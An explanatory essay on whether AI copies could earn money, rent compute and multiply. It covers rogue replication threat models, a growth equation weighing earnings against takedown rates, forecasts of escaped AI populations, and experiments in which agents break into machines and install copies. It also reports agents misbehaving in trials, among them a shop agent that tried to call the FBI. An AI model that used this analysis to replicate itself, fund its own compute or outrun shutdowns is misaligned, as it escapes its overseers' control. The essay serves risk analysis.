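# How AI earnings could buy compute and run more copies, and what could break the loop

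## The argument that money, compute and copies compound

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that does paid work could, in principle, spend its income on computers, run more instances of itself on them, and have those instances do paid work too. Some writers on AI risk think that a capable system could grow this way from a few instances into a very large population, much as savings grow with compound interest. AI companies already run a version of this loop when they spend their revenue on data centres.

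A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, its weights, and copying a file costs almost nothing. Running the model is expensive because it takes specialised chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has influenced much of the thinking on this subject, noted on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that a new chip can run an AI as capable as any other once someone has copied the file onto it, whereas a child has to learn everything from scratch.

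Compute is computer hardware that can run AI models, or time on that hardware, which customers usually rent by the hour. A copy is one running instance of an AI system that can work independently of the others. Every copy needs compute, so the supply of compute limits the number of copies, and compute is for sale. The number of AI chips can double in a year, while the human population cannot, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page for October 2026, the computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months.

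Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own or rented hardware. But developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model hosted by its developer or another provider.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He wanted to show that the danger does not depend on the kind of AI that earlier writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined, one vastly more intelligent than any person.

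Karnofsky's figures come from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run a system that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He assumed 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer) for training and 10^14 per second for running. The computation used for training would then be enough for 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. So whoever had just trained the first such system could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

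Karnofsky then introduces the loop. Copies that can do the work of well-paid people can earn money, which they or their owners can use to buy or rent more hardware. He thought this could quickly lead to a population of billions, but he did not estimate how quickly. His arithmetic covers only the size of the starting population, and he supports the compounding with a plausible sentence or two about engineers, scientists and traders being well paid.

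Even the starting population depends heavily on the assumptions. Karnofsky assumed a system built around 2036 with a training run some two thousand times larger than the largest known to Epoch AI by mid-2026, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each copy needed as much compute to run as he assumed, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would run about 160,000 copies for a year. A human-level system that took much less compute to train would therefore start with far fewer copies.

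Other estimates fall in between. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027, and asks readers to picture a country of 50 million geniuses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the hardware that existed in October 2025. It compared the amount of text OpenAI's models process in a day with the amount a person gets through in a working day, which it estimated either from thinking speed or from the text a model needs to finish a task of known length. The two methods disagree widely, which is one reason the 90 per cent range runs from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate also applies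 only to tasks that AI could do at the time.

A company would own all of these populations and run them on hardware it already has. A single copy that escaped a company's control would start with none of that hardware, so nearly all of its eventual population would have to come from growth.

Karnofsky also described a second loop, in which AIs could research how to use computing power more efficiently, so that the same chips run more copies, which do more research. This requires research skill and machines to experiment on, but the AIs don't need to earn money, find customers or rent computers. A better method spreads to every existing chip as fast as someone can install it. It would also help the commercial loop by making each copy cheaper to run. Obstacles that might stop an AI from earning and renting, such as identity checks or a shortage of customers, would hardly affect the research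 loop.

### Earning, buying compute, starting copies

The commercial loop has three steps, and it stops if any one of them fails.

The loop depends on the copies earning money, and Shulman gives rough estimates of how much, which Karnofsky's essay does not. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars can do work worth $100 an hour, it earns back its price in a few weeks. In June 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he calculated that an AI earning the same wage would make close to $1 million a year, because it could work all 8,760 hours without sleep or holidays. His highest figure, from the earlier Dwarkesh interview, is close to $10 million a year from a future version of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. He reached it by taking the pay of the world's best software engineers and multiplying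 by four to account for working around the clock.

Shulman presents these sums as conditional. They depend on one chip being able to do the whole job of a highly skilled professional. They also use today's wages, which reflect the scarcity of people's skills and might fall once millions of copies have the same skills.

History also gives some reason for caution, because decades of buying more computers have not set off runaway growth. Shulman estimates in the 80,000 Hours interview that a doubling of the world's computing power has historically brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. He thinks this is because computers could do only a small share of the tasks in the economy, so the tasks that still needed people soon limited the value of extra computing power. He expects each doubling of computing power to bring at least a full doubling in revenue as AI takes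 over whole jobs. Much of the disagreement about the loop is over whether that will happen. If an AI can do 90 per cent of a job but needs a person for the rest, running more copies is not enough to increase its income.

The earnings then have to buy compute. Renting a server rarely requires anyone to appear in person, and Karnofsky thought that AIs acting alone might manage it through human allies or by posing as ordinary customers. They would still depend, as much as any other customer, on people who own the machines and are willing to rent them out, and on those who make chips and keep power stations running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when that dependence might end. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could maintain and expand their own population without human labour. Lee gives this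 less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, mainly because robots, mines and factories take so long to build and maintain. On either view, a population that started compounding today would still have to buy from people for some years.

Finally, the compute has to run working copies. Moving the model file is the easy part, but a new copy also needs tools, accounts, work and a way to get paid for it. Until it has them, it costs money and earns none.

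The number of copies grows only if the average copy earns enough to pay for more than one replacement before it is lost. Investigators who shut down a hundred copies a week would eventually eliminate a population of fixed size, but they would fall further behind each week if the population doubled every month. By the time the threat is obvious, there may be too many copies, in too many places, to remove. The argument matters to people who worry about losing control of AI because an AI could reach that point with a modest profit and enough time, even without a decisive advantage at the outset.

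Karnofsky thought a single escaped AI would be most dangerous in a world that had deliberately kept human-level AI to a tiny share of its computers. He quotes Shulman's description of that world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human helpers and earn money to expand. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people renting machines to run a trading strategy. If companies were already using AI everywhere, an escaped copy would have to compete with theirs for machines. Present conditions look more like this second world. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Karnofsky also worried about a world full of AI, because the companies' own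 AIs might turn out to be on the wrong side.

### Three versions of the loop

Writers who describe the loop often don't say who is running it. There are at least three possibilities, and evidence about one may not apply well to the others.

A **rogue model** runs its own weights on hardware that it has rented or broken into. It might be a closed model whose weights have leaked or an open-weight model that somebody set running. Its developer can't turn it off, but it must find machines powerful enough to run it and keep paying for them. The *AI 2027 rogue replication timeline*, a fictional scenario, depicts about 100,000 rogue AIs at large by November 2026, 70 per cent of which do nothing but make money. In the story, most of these earners pay the proceeds to the people and companies that launched them. Others work for nobody and complete the loop by spending what they earn on more copies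 of themselves.

Shulman himself gives this version a fairly small role. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he observed that there are a limited number of giant server farms and that people know where they are. AIs that had secretly gained control of the servers they run on might do better to stay there while the unsuspecting owners build more. He thought hostile AIs could still raise money early on, and pointed to North Korea, which gets some of its revenue by stealing funds around the world. That money could hire many people, he said, but it would not pay for a military on the scale of a nation's.

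A **rogue agent** is a program with no weights of its own. It acts by sending requests to someone else's model through an API and paying for each one. Some agents are little more than a few text files of instructions and memories, so a new copy needs hardly any hardware beyond what the provider supplies. But the model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can cut the agent off by closing its account.

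The third version is a **company** that reinvests what its AI earns. The AI has not escaped, and people decide how many copies to run. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, illustrated this with invented figures in which a developer spends $100 million on training a model, takes in $500 million in revenue and has $400 million left for the next one. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes her company in much the same terms in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), where revenue pays for the next round of compute and "The cycle compounds." From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's compute, measured by the electric power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts to about 1.9, and its annual recurring revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion.

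The company version of this loop exists and has grown quickly. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Revenue can also exceed spending on compute and infrastructure. Sacra, which publishes research on technology companies, puts the ratio at 1.72 for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

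Reinvested earnings don't account for all of this growth, though. OpenAI has committed to spending approximately $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, which is far more than it was taking in at the end of 2025. The biggest developers plan to build substantially more than their profits would cover, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes, and investors make up much of the difference. If capital really can double in a short time, Shulman expects investors to be keen to provide the money but to ask for a much higher return, as quoted in *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*. A rogue model or agent would find it much harder to borrow. Unless it stole the money or found a backer, it would have to pay for each new copy out of what its existing copies had earned.

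## When the loop grows and when it dies out

In 2024 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a researcher at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, suggested a simple test of whether an AI could keep itself going. If a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, costs $1 an hour to rent, the AI would have to earn $1 an hour, continuously and without help. He thought an AI that could do this would set off something like an exponential process, although he expected the number of copies to level off eventually.

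A copy that earned exactly $1 an hour would pay its rent and have nothing left over. It couldn't afford a second copy, or a replacement if its provider closed its account or its server failed. So at Segerie's threshold, an AI can survive without a sponsor only as long as nothing goes wrong. To grow, a population of copies has to earn more than its rent. How much more depends on the price of a new copy and how long copies last.

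### Covering costs and outrunning takedowns

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets separate conditions for survival and for growth. A "self-sovereign agent" is an AI system that pays for its own operation and keeps running without human involvement.

They say an agent breaks even when its expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, at least covers its operating cost. They add up five costs: running the model, paying for outside tools and APIs, renting servers and storage, transaction fees, and retries (money wasted on failed attempts). These can overlap. For example, a copy that runs its own weights on a rented chip pays for the model through its server bill, so that money should count only once.

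Whether an agent breaks even can depend on how often it has to retry. For example, an agent might attempt a job every hour, spend $2 on each attempt and receive $10 whenever a customer accepts the work. If one attempt in four succeeds, it takes in an average of $2.50 an hour and keeps 50 cents. If one in five succeeds, it only breaks even.

Running costs vary a lot with how people set an agent up. The developer MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations, the same as Segerie's figure. But Qu and colleagues point out that some popular agent frameworks cost far more because they use so much computation.

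The other condition is that the agent has to start new copies faster than people shut down existing ones. Only new copies that end up working count towards this rate.

The paper uses these conditions to define four levels of independence. At level 1, a person supplies the accounts, computing and money, and can end the agent by stopping the program or revoking its credentials. A level 2 agent controls its own funds and breaks even, which is roughly Segerie's threshold. But it still runs on one host or through one account, so whoever controls that can stop it no matter how much money it has. A level 3 agent can set up copies of itself on other machines, passing on its keys, instructions and memory, so the lineage continues when individual copies disappear. A level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code, test the changes and undo the ones that fail, which it would need to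 do because platforms change their rules and sources of income disappear.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no level 4 agent exists yet. They mention partial examples, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, an environment where agents with wallets reproduce and compete. Most such systems depend on a single source of income, usually selling joke cryptocurrencies.

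They also answer the objection that agents will cost more than they earn. They argue that an agent needn't be profitable at everything or all the time, because it could survive on one narrow line of work or on occasional good periods. This is a fair reply about survival, since savings can cover an agent's costs through a bad week. But growth depends on the average over good and bad weeks, and copies can still lose their accounts while they have no work.

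Some people expect cloud providers and governments to prevent such agents. The paper's answer is that central control "affects prevalence, not existence." Such agents could therefore still exist, but their prevalence is most of what matters to anyone worried about a population growing out of control.

### The growth rate and the replacement ratio

If copies have to pay for their own successors, the two conditions fit into one equation, which needs five quantities:

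- *r*, earnings: what one copy earns per hour after payment fees.
- *c*, running cost: what one copy costs per hour in compute, tools and failed attempts. The difference, *r* − *c*, is the margin.
- *K*, set-up cost: the one-off cost of bringing another copy online, including the account it needs.
- *δ*, takedown rate: the share of copies that disappear each hour because of bans, shutdowns or failures. The average copy lasts 1/*δ* hours.
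- *s*: the share of the margin that goes into new copies. An owner might take the rest.

Each copy sets aside *s*(*r* − *c*) dollars an hour, which is enough to start *s*(*r* − *c*)/*K* new copies an hour. Over the same hour a share *δ* of the existing copies disappears. The population therefore grows at the hourly rate

*s*(*r* − *c*)/*K* − *δ*

and shrinks if this number is negative. Dividing the rate of new copies by the rate of losses gives the replacement ratio, which is how many new copies the average copy pays for before it disappears:

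*ρ* = *s*(*r* − *c*)/(*Kδ*)

The loop grows only if *ρ* is greater than one. Epidemiologists predict whether an outbreak will spread using a similar number, the average number of people each infected person infects.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a copy earns $2.50 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. A new copy costs $200, the average copy lasts 30 days, and all of the margin goes into new copies. The 50-cent margin then pays for a new copy every 400 hours, or about 17 days. The average copy pays for 1.8 new ones over its 30 days, and the population doubles in about 26 days.

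If the average copy lasts only 14 days, *ρ* is 0.84 and the population halves about every two months. The copies eventually die out even though they are as capable as before, earn the same amount, and still pass Segerie's test with 50 cents an hour to spare.

The earnings needed for growth are *c* + *Kδ*/*s*, the running cost plus an allowance for replacing lost copies. This comes to about $2.28 an hour with a 30-day life and about $2.60 an hour with a 14-day life.

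Now suppose that a copy earns $20 an hour and has an average life of 30 days, with the other numbers unchanged. The margin is $18 an hour, a copy pays for a successor in 11 hours, and *ρ* is about 65. Cutting the average life to 14 days still leaves *ρ* at 30 and lengthens the doubling time only from 7.8 to 8.0 hours. To stop this population from growing, its opponents would have to shut down the average copy within 11 hours.

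An eight-hour doubling time leaves out the time it takes to get a new copy working. If every copy needs two days after payment before it earns anything, the $20 population doubles in about 27 hours instead of eight. The same delay lengthens the $2.50 population's doubling time only from 26 days to 29. So delays would probably limit a very profitable loop before a shortage of money did.

These are averages, and a small population can die out through bad luck even when conditions favour growth. If gains and losses happen at random at the rates above, the chance that a single copy and all its descendants die out is 1/*ρ*. With a *ρ* of 1.8, that is 56 per cent for one copy and about 0.3 per cent for ten. The calculation assumes that copies disappear independently, which wouldn't be true if one provider hosted all ten and closed their accounts on the same day.

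Where the copies keep their money also matters. In one of three arrangements that Qu and colleagues describe, copies pay into a shared wallet, as the equation assumes. The other copies could then use a lost copy's savings, but the developer who set up the wallet could stop the whole population by withdrawing the funds.

Copies with independent wallets don't have this weakness. But if each copy holds the only key to its wallet, its savings are lost when it stops running, so it has to survive a full 400 hours for each successor it buys. In the $2.50 example, this lowers the average number of successors from 1.8 to about 1.35 and raises the average life needed for growth from 17 days to 24.

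In the third arrangement, each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. This makes *s* less than one. The $2.50 population could give up at most 44 per cent of its margin without shrinking. Qu and colleagues expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear first, since developers profit from both. If they are right, the developers who launch the earliest populations may slow their growth by taking money out.

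### What each friction does

The factors that could slow the loop affect different terms of the equation. The table shows how each one changes the two 30-day examples. The sizes of the changes are again only illustrative.

| Friction | Change | *ρ* if a copy earns $2.50 | *ρ* if a copy earns $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.8 | 65 |
| Competition, or copies duplicating each other's work | *r* falls by 20% | 0 | 50 |
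| Scarce compute | *c* rises by 20% | 0.36 | 63 |
| Identity checks and account limits | *K* doubles | 0.9 | 32 |
| Detection and bans | *δ* doubles | 0.9 | 32 |
| An owner taking a cut | *s* falls by half | 0.9 | 32 |

Any one of these stops the population that earns $2.50 from growing. The population that earns $20 would still grow quickly with all five together, at a *ρ* of about 6.

The thin-margin loop is sensitive to prices because its margin is the small difference between two larger numbers. A 1 per cent fall in earnings cuts *ρ* by 5 per cent when a copy earns $2.50, but by only 1.1 per cent when it earns $20. A modest rise in rents could therefore do more to stop a barely profitable population than an expensive programme of identity checks. The same rise would have almost no effect on a very profitable population, and even doubling the set-up cost would matter little.

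Some frictions don't belong to a single term. A limit on how much hardware an account can rent raises *K* if every few copies need a new account. If no new accounts are available, the limit caps the number of copies. Scarce compute can raise prices or leave a provider with nothing to rent.

The equation also treats its terms as fixed, but they would probably become less favorable as the population grew. The first copies would take the best-paid work they could find, leaving lower-paid work for later ones. A larger population would have to outbid more customers for chips, and would give providers and police more reason to look for it. Each of these changes would lower *ρ*, and growth stops when *ρ* falls to one.

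Suppose that every doubling of the population lowers earnings per copy by 10 per cent. Starting from 100 copies that each earn $2.50 an hour, growth would stop at about 185 copies. Starting from 100 that each earn $20 an hour, it would continue to about 160 million, if the world had enough spare chips to run them. Starting with eight times the earnings per copy would allow 20 more doublings.

A population that has levelled off can still be hard to remove. New copies keep replacing those that disappear, which is why Segerie compared such an AI to an endemic virus. If investigators shut down half the copies at once, the survivors face less competition for work and chips, and the population grows back. A lasting change, such as higher set-up costs, lowers the level it returns to.

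Forecasts that leave out this levelling-off can produce very large numbers. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a simulator built by Palisade Research, an AI security lab. Palisade used the success rates and copying times from tests in which AI agents broke into computers and installed working copies of a model, and assumed that the copies would do the same. Within twelve hours the simulation had 13,000 copies, which from a single starting copy is a doubling every 53 minutes. Palisade assumed an unlimited supply of vulnerable computers and calls the result an upper limit.

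### The forecast of 100,000 rogue AIs

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, by the forecaster Alvin Ånestrand (2025), is one of the few attempts to put a date and a number on the loop. Its rogue replication scenario includes 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026. Ånestrand wrote it as an alternative to AI 2027, a well-known scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI development accelerates very rapidly.

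He supposed that a company would develop the first AI that could replicate over the cloud without human help in early 2026, and that somebody would release a similarly capable model as open source about six months later. Some people would run it carelessly, and others would launch it on purpose, usually with cryptocurrency to get it started. The copies would put most of what they earned into more compute. Governments would respond too slowly to prevent several months of exponential growth, and in November the population would still be below the point where bottlenecks make further growth difficult.

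Ånestrand didn't assume these AIs would be especially clever. His companion post, *what if agent 4 breaks out*, describes those that start replicating in mid-2026 as too dumb to matter much for its comparison of scenarios. In his scenario, the population reaches about a million in early 2027, after a stronger model leaks and replaces most of the earlier ones, and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

The growth he imagined is not extreme by the arithmetic above. If people had launched 100 copies at the start of July 2026, the population would have had to double every 12 days to reach 100,000 by the start of November. With the $200 set-up cost and 30-day life of the earlier example, a margin of 75 cents an hour would have been enough. At the original 50 cents, people would have had to launch about 3,800 copies to reach the same total.

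A large population wouldn't prove that the loop was growing by itself. In the example with a 14-day life, where copies fail to replace themselves, people could sustain a population of about 8,750 by launching 100 new copies every day. Sustaining 100,000 would take over 1,100 launches a day, which would cost almost $230,000 a day if each needed $200. Many of the AIs in Ånestrand's scenario start with money from people or governments, so repeated funding might account for some of his 100,000.

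Nothing reported by early December 2026 comes close to the forecast. In October, Anthropic said that no fully autonomous rogue replicator existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. The same month, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken out of their containment and hacked into other people's systems. His main example is the attack by a swarm of agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He still considered full escape hypothetical. At the end of October, Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also described self-replication as still to come.

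The evidence supports the scenario better on technical ability. In Palisade's experiments, which The Decoder reported in May 2026, the success rate at breaking into a computer and starting a copy there rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. An agent based on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, moved between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and left a working copy in each country. But the researchers chose its targets, which had weak defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". As far as he knew, nobody had done this outside a lab.

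A more recent Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), tested whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, could complete the whole sequence in a simplified setting. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman thought that replicators small enough to run on such devices might follow soon after, perhaps with a doubling time of days.

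In this experiment, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model, not a copy of itself, on eight simulated devices that the researchers had left open to it (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*). It reached all eight in four of five trials. No model that could do the job reliably was small enough to fit on the devices. Even a small model ran very slowly on this kind of hardware, as 15 television boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second.

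Experts disagreed about how worried to be. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the paper, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the possibility, given the rogue AI activity of the previous three months, but said nobody yet knew how likely it was.

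These experiments leave out the most important part of the commercial loop, which is earning enough to pay for compute. The AIs took over machines instead of renting them, so they didn't need to find customers or make a profit. Stolen compute costs almost nothing to run, but a population that relied on it would have to keep breaking into new machines faster than owners removed it from the old ones. Success at that is weak evidence that an AI could earn $2.28 an hour. Ånestrand needed his AIs to replicate, earn and stay online all at once, and the published tests cover only replication.

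A lack of reports can't rule out small populations. A few dozen copies that did lawful work and paid their bills might look like any other customer. But a population like Ånestrand's 100,000 AIs would have been very hard to miss, because a fifth of them were waging cyberwarfare and others were attacking power grids and water plants while governments rushed to set up teams to hunt them.

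## What AI agents have earned

AI companies take in tens of billions of dollars a year, but their customers pay to use a model and have to find profitable work for it themselves. A copy in the loop would have to sell its own work at a profit. The evidence on whether AI agents can do this comes from tests on freelance projects, a few small shops, trading contests, and programs built to cover their own running costs. In nearly all of these, people supplied the starting money and the accounts.

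### Freelance work

Freelance work suits an AI copy better than most jobs do, because clients advertise it online and receive the results as files. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measures how much of this work AI agents can do, using 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

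Each agent received the client's brief and any accompanying files. Three evaluators compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. The professionals had charged $1,720 for those six, out of $143,991 for all 240. Nobody paid the agents this money, and the researchers provided the work and covered the agents' costs, so the index measures what an agent might have earned if clients had already hired it.

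Many of the failures were basic. The evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of the submissions, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupt or unusable files in 18 per cent. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Scores have risen quickly since then. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 could complete 15.8 per cent of the projects, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent. Better models may explain only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the working conditions and raised the spending limit. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work until it was good enough or the money ran out. The limit was $30 per project when the index was launched,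 according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but $50 for the newer models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

These limits matter because an agent pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. The table compares the limits with the average income per attempt. One column assumes that the completed projects were worth the average $633, and the next assumes $287, the average for the six that Manus completed.

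| Agent | Projects completed | Income per attempt at $633 a project | Income per attempt at $287 a project | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $16 | $7 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $18 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $24 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $45 | $150 |

If it spent up to its limit on every attempt, Opus 4.8 would make $3 per attempt on the more generous assumption. In every other case, an agent that spent up to its limit would lose money. Actual spending was lower because the testers chose limits that most attempts would not reach. Some of these agents may therefore have been profitable on paper, but the published scores aren't enough to tell without figures for average spending.

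An agent would do much better if it could choose its jobs. If it found $200 projects at which it succeeded half the time, and spent $50 on each attempt, its profit would average $50 per attempt. This is plausible because models are much better at some kinds of work than others. They can finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, and the Center for AI Safety found that their success rate did not fall as projects got longer.

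But an agent also needs to know when its work is good enough to send, and AI is still a poor judge of that. The Center for AI Safety used an AI agent to grade the submissions, and the agent approved 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, whereas people approved 6.25 per cent. A freelancer that relied on this agent's grades would disappoint at least three in five of its clients.

The index may understate what agents could earn from programming. It leaves out back-end development, the part of a website or app that users don't see, because evaluators could not easily check it on their platform. The index may also overstate what agents could earn from other work, because it excludes jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

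Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. An agent can sell something without meeting that standard, but clients will pay less for work they have to check and repair.

### From finished work to profit

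Even an agent that scored highly on such tests might lack many of the skills a freelancer needs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and found that their tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A freelancer usually has to find the client, win the job and work out what the client wants before there is a brief.

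A new agent would start at a disadvantage on Upwork. The freelancers who supplied projects for the index had completed an average of 89 jobs there and had reviews from that work. A copy of an agent would have the same skills, but a new account would have no reviews. Unsuccessful applications also cost money. If an agent spent 50 cents on each application and won one job in twenty, it would spend $10 on applications per job won.

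After the agent delivers the work, the client may ask for changes, demand a refund or not pay. Each round of changes uses more compute. A person could threaten to sue a client who refused to pay, but an AI agent has no legal standing to sue.

The money also has to reach the agent. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent has no identity as a natural person, so it can't easily use ordinary banks. It can control a cryptocurrency wallet, since anyone with the right key can spend the money in it, but most clients expect to pay in ordinary currency. A person or company could hold a bank account for the agent, but the account holder could keep the money, and the bank could still freeze it.

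Qu and colleagues also note that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together. One of their few examples of actual income is an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 for each hour of the week, slightly above Segerie's threshold of $1. But it is only about 10 cents per post, so the agent would have lost money if each post cost more than that to write and publish.

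More work doesn't necessarily bring proportionally more sales either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). If both percentages applied to the same programmers, each release would have taken more than twice as much coding activity as before.

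The study covers people who used AI, and they may have been the bottleneck because they still had to decide what to build, test it and approve it. An agent working alone might do these things faster, but it would still need buyers for the software. If ten copies write ten times as much code but find only twice as many buyers, earnings per copy fall by 80 per cent, even before competition pushes prices down.

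### Shops run by AI

Running a shop tests more of the process, because the agent has to buy stock, set prices and attract customers. Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that began with a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the first version, from 2025, a model received $500, ordered goods from simulated suppliers and paid $2 a day for its vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the simulation.

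Every model also had runs that went badly wrong. In one run, which the company's founders discussed on the podcast Latent Space, Claude tried to call the FBI about the $2 daily charge.

A later version simulates a full year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in it, a profit of about 86 cents per simulated hour. The suppliers and customers were also simulated, so this result is weak evidence of how many real people would have bought anything.

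Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea with real goods in 2025. In *Project Vend*, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It missed some easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. Employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money over time.

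The second phase went better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), by December the business rarely had a losing week and had expanded to New York and London. Claudius ran on newer models and could now see what it had paid for each item. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considered one of the most useful changes.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, the chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused, so customers could exploit a business run this way by complaining.

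The office shops are the most encouraging evidence that an agent can run a business at a profit. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, claimed in June 2026 that people could not do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But people were already doing much of the work. They delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and made sure that Claudius checked with someone before each purchase. They also corrected its mistakes, such as a plan to sign an onion contract that would have broken US law. The shop was in Anthropic's building, and its customers were Anthropic employees.

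Anthropic gives no figure for the cost of this help or of running the models. The profitable weeks show that Claudius could sell things for more than they cost, but not that it could cover those other expenses. It did worse outside the company. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, which bankrupted the business, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

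Andon Labs has since opened two businesses to the public, and there are figures for what the AI costs at each. The first is Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by an agent called Luna. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna a debit card and $100,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and manages three employees.

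In its first five months, the shop took in about $20,000 and spent about the same amount on AI, not counting stock, wages or rent, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The AI spending averages roughly $5.50 an hour around the clock, several times the hourly cost MiniMax reports for its M2.5 model.

Just over $60,000 of the original money was left. Counting the $20,000 of revenue, about $60,000 had gone out of the account. Five months' rent would be $37,500, and the remaining $22,500 could hardly have paid for the stock, the AI and three people's wages. Andon Labs probably paid some of these bills separately, which would make the true loss larger. Other reports describe worse results. SFGate, as quoted by Slashdot, said revenue was far below the cost of the AI, and Entrepreneur put the loss at $62,000 after only four months.

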